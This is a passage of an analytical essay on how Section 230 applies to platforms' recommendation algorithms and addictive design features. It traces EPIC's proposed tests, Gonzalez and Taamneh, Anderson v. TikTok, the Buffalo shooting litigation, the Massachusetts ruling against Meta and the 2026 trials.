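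The states suing Meta allege that it has a duty not to maximize usage without limit, whatever the posts are about. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in 2021 that Instagram looked most closely at five predictions when ranking its feed, including whether a user would linger on a post, like it or comment on it. EPIC argued that Meta could comply with the duty by ranking posts by their relevance to the user or by the user's stated preferences. Meta would not have to find or remove any posts, and the duty would come from its role as a business that designs products, so both answers under the 2025 test are no and Section 230 does not apply. The 2022 test gives the same result, since nobody could sue a teenager who posts vacation photos over how Meta ranks them.

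EPIC applied similar reasoning to other features. Meta could replace infinite scroll with a button for loading more posts, let users start videos themselves, and send notifications in less frequent batches. These are easier cases than the feed, because users could still see the same posts in the same order. Changing what a feed maximizes changes which posts people see first, and Meta can argue that choosing those posts is a publisher's job.

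### The argument for protecting all ranking

Google and its supporters argued that a platform that selects and arranges other people's material is publishing it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a nonprofit that works on free expression and privacy online, supported this argument on technical grounds in a brief with six technologists. A typical Facebook user might have more than 1,000 new posts from friends waiting at each login, so Facebook has to choose which to show first. Even showing the newest posts first amounts to recommending recent ones. Newspapers make the same kind of choice when they put one story on the front page and another on page 26.

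Their brief also disputed the family's distinctions, including the one between search engines, which respond to a request, and systems that push material at users. When someone types "politics podcast" into Spotify, Spotify still chooses which podcasts to show, and Google personalizes perhaps 5% to 40% of the top results for a query using something other than the query. The Center for Democracy & Technology added that "targeted" has no standard technical meaning. One common method, collaborative filtering, recommends an item because people who liked one thing also liked another, and doesn't require the platform to know what either item contains. Usenet readers could use a system of this kind in 1994, two years before Congress passed Section 230.

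The technologists' point is a strong answer to the family, whose theory depended on a boundary between displaying and recommending. It is less damaging to EPIC's examples, because a court can decide whether LinkedIn's algorithm disadvantaged women without deciding where display ends and recommendation begins. The point matters more when a plaintiff complains that the platform showed someone a particular harmful post, as in *Gonzalez*.

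The textual argument appears in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Internet Law Scholars to US Supreme Court*. The scholars relied on Section 230's definitions covering services that pick, choose and organize content, and argued that even a bare automated recommendation does this. They added that holding a platform liable partly because of what someone else's post says would treat the platform as a publisher in the common-law sense that Congress adopted. Section 230 protects users in the same words as platforms, so they warned that if it doesn't cover recommending a post, people who like or retweet someone else's post could be liable for what it says.

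The point about users is good, and EPIC does not answer it in its brief. But the definitions help Google less than the scholars suggest, because they determine only which companies can invoke Section 230. Google qualified, and the Ninth Circuit still denied it immunity for sharing advertising revenue. The Department of Justice relied on the same definitions to argue more narrowly that organizing a post does not make a platform its co-developer.

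Platforms use ranking to moderate, by pushing down posts that come close to breaking their rules while leaving them available to people who look for them. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that if ranking creates liability, platforms will remove more posts outright. A restaurant review site might delete a detailed negative review when the owner threatens to sue, but it would have no such reason to delete a positive one. Fear of lawsuits might also keep some companies from ever launching a better ranking system.

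One of the six technologists was Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI's *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies*, a short statement about the filing, warns that a legal distinction based on the type of algorithm would discourage the safe and beneficial algorithms CHAI wants to create. It also says platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harmful effects. EPIC could agree with much of that. This liability standard is harder to reconcile with the brief Stray joined, which would give a platform immunity if it contributed to harm only through its ranking of users' posts.

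The technologists' evidence also complicates EPIC's proposal for Meta's feed. Platforms cannot observe relevance directly, and users often don't rate what they see, so platforms infer what people want from behavior such as how long they look at a post. A feed that ranks by relevance may therefore use much of the same data as one that maximizes usage. When Facebook tested a purely chronological feed in 2018, users marked more posts as irrelevant, and measures of spam, misinformation and harassment rose sharply. These results are a reason to keep ranking, but they don't show that Facebook has to rank for maximum usage.

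### The US government's position

The Department of Justice argued that Section 230 barred the claim that YouTube hosted ISIS videos but not the claim that it recommended them. If YouTube had put an ISIS video on someone's homepage with the message "You should watch this," the message would be YouTube's own words, and the department argued that Section 230 would not cover it. The Center for Democracy & Technology also accepted that Section 230 does not protect a platform's explicit endorsements. The two disagreed about the "Up next" list, which the department said carries an implicit message that this particular viewer will like the video.

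This would not have given the family everything they wanted, because a court would have to analyze the recommendation as if the video were on somebody else's site, ignoring that YouTube hosted it and failed to take it down. The court could still consider what the video contained. The Department of Justice said that the algorithm's treating ISIS videos like any others did not matter for immunity, but could matter for whether Google had aided terrorism. The government expected the family to have difficulty proving that Google had done so, and asked the Court to send the case back for a ruling on that question.

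The government's approach separates hosting from recommending more cleanly than EPIC's 2022 test does. Its weakness is that search results also carry an implicit message, since putting a page at the top implies that it is probably worth reading. The Department of Justice noted that YouTube's suggestions appear without a specific query, and it treated videos from channels a user subscribes to as ordinary hosting because the user had asked for them. But that brings back the distinction between requested and unrequested material, which the technologists had shown to be blurry.

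### EPIC's answer, component by component

EPIC argued in 2025 that courts should not rule on recommender systems as a whole. A recommender has many components, each with its own design choices, and requiring a change to one might force a platform to monitor or remove posts, while changing another would not. EPIC said courts should look at the particular claim, the feature it targets and the alternative design the plaintiff proposes. This approach is sensible, and it avoids the technologists' objection because courts don't have to decide whether recommendation in general is publishing.

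EPIC used the same reasoning to limit *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a suit over a user's death from drugs bought through a website that recommended discussion groups. EPIC said the Ninth Circuit had held only that neutral recommendations do not make a site a co-developer of illegal content. That reading is too narrow, because the judges also wrote that the site was acting as a publisher when it recommended groups and sent notifications. EPIC can still distinguish the case, because the harm in *Dyroff* came from what users said to each other, while the states object to Meta's feed regardless of what it shows.

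EPIC did not identify any component whose redesign would trigger Section 230. Components that respond to what a post says are the difficult ones. Suppose a plaintiff argues that a platform should recommend posts promoting eating disorders less often to teenagers. The platform could leave every post up, but it would have to find these posts to demote them. EPIC's test covers duties to "monitor, edit, or remove" content and doesn't mention demoting it. If finding posts counts as monitoring, the answer to EPIC's first question is yes, and the claim depends entirely on where the duty comes from.

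Plaintiffs also have a practical problem because platforms usually raise Section 230 at the start of a case, before they have to hand over internal documents. A plaintiff may know what a feed showed her but not whether the cause was the algorithm's objective, its training data or a failed filter. EPIC did not explain how precisely she would have to identify the responsible component at that stage.

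## The Supreme Court's 2023 decision and the rulings since

On May 18, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled for the platforms in the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, holding that recommending ISIS videos did not count as aiding and abetting terrorism. Under that holding, the Gonzalez family would lose however the justices read Section 230, so the Court disposed of *Gonzalez* in a short unsigned opinion without interpreting the statute.

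### Taamneh and the unsigned opinion

The justices had trouble with Section 230 when they heard *Gonzalez* that February. They kept asking the family's lawyer how to separate recommending a video from displaying it, and several said his answers confused them. Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet." The National Law Review's *The Nine Greatest Experts on the Internet, NOT!* observed that they were far more comfortable in the *Taamneh* argument, which was about what counts as knowingly providing substantial assistance.

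In the unanimous *Taamneh* decision, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the platforms' algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content" and match any content with any user likely to view it. Matching some ISIS videos with some users did not turn passive assistance into "active abetting." According to the law-firm article site JD Supra, the Court reasoned that recommendation algorithms are part of the infrastructure that filters everything on a platform, and that Twitter did nothing further with ISIS content once they were running. The remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to stop ISIS from using their services. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court was "leery" of imposing liability for that without a strong showing that the companies had knowingly assisted the attack.

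Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade magazine, suggested that companies might cite the "agnostic" passage in lawsuits over other harms, such as damage to teenagers' mental health. The passage should help them less in those cases. Aiding and abetting requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to infer from an algorithm that treats every video alike, but a product can be defective even if its designer was indifferent to how people would use it. Thomas also limited the passage to the algorithms "as presented here," so a court could still rule differently on a complaint alleging that a platform had tuned its system to favor ISIS.

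In *Gonzalez*, the Court declined to address Section 230 because the complaint appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief." It vacated the Ninth Circuit's 2021 judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Taamneh*. The 2021 ruling was no longer binding precedent, but the older decisions behind it still protected recommendations, *Dyroff* in the Ninth Circuit and *Force* in the Second.

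EPIC has since offered the two rulings as an example of courts dismissing weak claims without Section 230. In its 2025 brief, EPIC wrote that judges often find this easier than deciding whether the statute applies. The rulings show that such dismissals are possible, since the platforms won before anyone had to exchange evidence. But Google spent almost seven years defending a complaint that stated little or no claim, although much of that time went to arguing about Section 230 itself. In *Taamneh*, a federal appeals court had found the same kind of allegations sufficient for the case to proceed.

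### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, disagreed with the other circuits in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had put a "Blackout Challenge" video on a child's "For You Page," and she died attempting the challenge. The court held that TikTok's recommendation of the video was TikTok's own expression. Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for information that someone else provides, so it did not protect TikTok from this claim.

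Under both of EPIC's tests, the main question is whether a claim treats the platform as a publisher. The Third Circuit avoided that question in *Anderson* by relying on Section 230's requirement that the information come from someone else. If a recommendation is the platform's own information, a court does not need to ask what the platform would have to do to avoid liability.

A New York appeals court rejected this theory the following year in a case about the 2022 massacre at a Buffalo supermarket, where a white teenager killed ten Black people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the social media companies whose platforms he had used, alleging that recommendation algorithms had shown him racist and violent material and that the platforms were defective because they were addictive. Justice Lindley (2025), in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, wrote for the majority that Section 230 barred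 all of their claims. *Anderson* was the only appellate decision that supported the plaintiffs on algorithms. Lindley objected that nearly every large platform recommends content, so if recommending users' posts made them the platform's own speech, platforms would be liable for every defamatory post they recommended. Congress had passed Section 230 to prevent that result.

This is a serious objection to *Anderson* as the Third Circuit wrote it. It is weaker against the narrower view the Department of Justice took in *Gonzalez*, under which the platform's own message is only that a viewer will probably like the video, and that message is not defamatory even if the video is.

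Lindley also relied on *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a similar suit over the murder of nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina. The Fourth Circuit had dismissed that suit, likening Facebook's sorting of posts to newspaper editing. The Buffalo plaintiffs answered that they were suing over addiction, regardless of what the posts were about. Lindley replied that nobody could plausibly claim the gunman would have murdered Black people after becoming addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos.

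Justice Nowak, dissenting, reasoned that the same complaints also covered autoplay, infinite scroll, overnight notifications and weak parental controls, all of which the companies could have changed without reviewing or removing any posts. This reasoning is close to that of EPIC's 2025 test, though Nowak drew it from *Lemmon* and other court decisions. Nowak would have gone further and held that a platform becomes a co-developer of content when it uses an algorithm to push different content to each user. EPIC's argument doesn't depend on that position.

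The Ninth Circuit returned to recommendations in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), where two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion over Facebook's alleged part in the violence against their people in Myanmar. They said Facebook's algorithm boosted hateful posts because those posts drew more reactions, and that the likes and comments taught users to write more of them. Judge Ryan Nelson's April 28 opinion held that Section 230 barred the claims because, under the circuit's precedents, "matching users with content is publishing conduct." The court did not need the vacated *Gonzalez* ruling to reach that result.

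None of the three judges on the panel was satisfied with those precedents. Marsha Berzon, who had urged the full court to reconsider them in *Gonzalez*, did so again, and William Fletcher joined her. According to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, she would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and would exclude recommending it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Nelson wrote separately that he would return to the old distinction between publishers and distributors, which could expose platforms to liability for harmful posts they knew about. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported in June that Meta was opposing the request.

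### The First Amendment problem

A plaintiff who wins on the *Anderson* argument may still lose the case. The Third Circuit took its premise from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. Justice Kagan wrote there that choosing which third-party speech to include in a compilation, and then organizing it, is "expressive activity of its own," and that the First Amendment therefore protects it. So if recommending a video is the platform's own speech, the platform loses Section 230 protection for the recommendation but can raise a First Amendment defense.

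TikTok had not raised that defense in *Anderson*, but the companies in the Buffalo case did. Lindley described their position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose," because Section 230 protects them if the claims concern other people's posts, and the First Amendment protects them if the recommendations are the platforms' own speech. Lindley thought the companies had both protections and would "under no circumstances" have neither.

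That last step goes too far. Newspapers have First Amendment rights in everything they print and still lose libel suits. A platform that had to defend recommendations as its own speech would have the same strong protection as a newspaper, which is well short of immunity. The argument is stronger on the facts of the Buffalo case, because the plaintiffs conceded that the First Amendment protected the racist material the gunman read.

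It is also unclear which recommendation algorithms *Moody* covers. Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Lindley thought the Buffalo complaints fell outside this exception because they alleged that the companies had picked material to maximize the gunman's engagement. But an algorithm may maximize engagement by responding to what each user clicks on and watches. Calling that an editorial choice requires treating the goal of keeping a user on the platform as a view about content.

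The platforms' position in *Taamneh* makes a First Amendment argument harder for them. It helped them in that case that their algorithms recommended content regardless of its substance, but such an argument is stronger if the algorithm reflects the company's judgments about what is worth seeing. A single feed can do both, for instance by demoting posts that break the platform's rules and ranking the rest by predicted clicks. A court may therefore need evidence about how the system works before it can say which parts are expression.

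Claims about features such as infinite scroll raise the problem less directly, because the plaintiff does not object to any message in the selection of posts. But a platform can still argue that how it presents posts is part of the compilation.

### Addictive design in Massachusetts

Plaintiffs won their most important victory on April 10, 2026, in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). The state alleged that Meta had designed Instagram to make teenagers use it compulsively and had misled the public about its safety. News From The States, a network of statehouse newsrooms, described the ruling as the first in which a state's highest court agreed that Section 230 does not block complaints about specific platform features.

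The complaint singled out four kinds of features. Instagram sends some forty types of notification by default. Its feeds never end, and its videos play automatically. Stories disappear after 24 hours, which plays on young users' fear of missing out. Rewards such as "likes" and new posts arrive at unpredictable intervals, as on a slot machine. The state alleged that Meta deliberately added a delay before a refreshed feed appears to heighten the anticipation.

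Justice Dalila Wendlandt drew on defamation law, as EPIC had in 2022, to work out what it means to treat someone as a publisher. She found two elements. The claim must make the defendant liable for communicating information to others, and the liability must rest on the content of that information. The first element was harder for the state because Meta's features involve publishing, but the second was missing. The state alleged that the features themselves kept teenagers on the app, whatever the posts contained. Meta argued that infinite scroll could not addict anyone without content to scroll through. Wendlandt accepted that the features need some content to work but held that this was not enough to satisfy the second element. The claims about misleading the public were easier because they concerned Meta's own statements.

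Her content element resembles the second condition of EPIC's 2022 test, which asks whether the plaintiff must prove that the platform published harmful information. The resemblance doesn't show that EPIC influenced the court, which listed EPIC's amicus brief among those it had received but never discussed it, and built its rule largely on the Fourth Circuit's *Henderson* decision. In that brief, EPIC argued for its newer test rather than the 2022 one. EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) welcomed the outcome but faulted the court for not adopting what EPIC called the Ninth Circuit's "more discerning test."

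EPIC's 2025 brief cites *Herrick v. Grindr* as an example of the but-for test producing a bad result, because the decision gave a company immunity for failing to protect a user from a stalker. Wendlandt, however, cited it as consistent with her rule, because the harm was traceable to content, namely the fake profiles. She explained *Force* the same way, since those plaintiffs had complained about what Hamas posted. The Gonzalez family's claim over ISIS videos would probably fail in Massachusetts for the same reason. The ruling also leaves some doubt about feeds that rank posts to maximize usage, since ranking was not one of the four features. But Wendlandt wrote that using algorithms to publish does not by itself bring a claim under Section 230, which suggests that a complaint about ranking could survive if it did not depend on what the posts said.

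The court confined itself to Section 230 and did not reach Meta's other grounds for dismissal.

### Two courts that stopped short

The Ninth Circuit had a chance to rule on much the same claims against Meta in the appeal for which EPIC wrote its 2025 brief. The trial judge had found that Section 230 barred some claims about some features and had let the rest proceed. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) because it came too early.

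A defendant in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. One exception covers immunity from suit, a right not to face a trial at all, which would be worthless if the defendant could enforce it only after the trial. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, which an appeals court can uphold after trial. Meta had pointed to a clause in the statute under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws, but Nguyen read the clause as merely overriding those laws. Four months earlier, the Massachusetts court had read the same words as granting immunity from suit, so it could hear Meta's appeal, though it ruled against Meta on Section 230.

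The Ninth Circuit did not adopt EPIC's test, and its opinion mentions EPIC only in the list of lawyers. Nguyen repeated the circuit's rule that Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying duty requires a platform to monitor users' content, but only to show that the defense is closely connected to the merits.

EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explained that the ruling matters because platforms that lose an early motion can no longer use an appeal to delay handing over internal documents. EFF called the result "absurd" and contrary to the statute's text and purpose. Trial judges can still dismiss cases early under Section 230, so the ruling harms platforms whose judge wrongly refuses to do so. Those platforms can ask the judge for permission to appeal immediately, but the judge denied Meta's request earlier in the litigation.

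New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took up the Buffalo case next. The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), a page about the free-speech group's amicus brief, described the issue as whether Section 230 immunizes the use of recommendation algorithms. On November 23 the court ruled 4–3 for Meta, Google and Reddit without deciding that question. It held that the gunman's acts were not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms, Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. The three dissenters, led by Judge Jenny Rivera, thought the families had alleged enough for the case to proceed and noted that the gunman had called himself an online "addict" in his diary.

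The majority opinion is unsigned and six paragraphs long. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the vote as 3–1–3 because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote separately. Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design. She disagreed with them about causation because the platforms had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then planned and carried out the murders himself. A footnote in the majority opinion limits the holding to that unusual situation, so a teenager who sues over her own addiction could still win in New York.

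The court considered Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan separately and upheld the dismissal of the claims against them under Section 230. The plaintiffs had argued that the statute did not apply because these services were also addictive, but they never specified in their complaints which features made them so. The dissenters agreed with the dismissal for at least Discord, Twitch and 4chan. The plaintiffs had acknowledged that those three don't use content-recommendation algorithms, so the part of the decision that rests on Section 230 has little bearing on recommendations. The court neither approved nor rejected Lindley's reasoning about the platforms that do use them.

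### The 2026 trials and the Supreme Court

While appeals courts argued over Section 230, some design claims reached juries. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said social media addiction had led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The verdict shows that a jury can find a platform's design responsible for a user's own injuries, the connection the Buffalo plaintiffs lacked. It doesn't settle how Section 230 applies, because judges decide that question.

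The trial judge in the states' case against Meta refused in June to end it without a trial, and opening statements were set to begin in Oakland on August 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The Ninth Circuit denied Meta's request for an emergency delay when it dismissed the appeal. Four states were to take part in this first trial, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). Meta told the court in July that the states' demands would come to more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026).

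In June, Meta also asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the Massachusetts decision. By August 24 it had asked the justices to hear the Ninth Circuit case, according to EPIC, which noted that the Court had denied all recent Section 230 petitions. The Ninth Circuit petition concerns when a platform may appeal, so the justices could take the case without addressing recommendations. The Massachusetts case would raise the meaning of "publisher" more directly. The Buffalo case is poorly suited to Supreme Court review for either side, because the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit failed under New York's law of causation, which the Court does not review.
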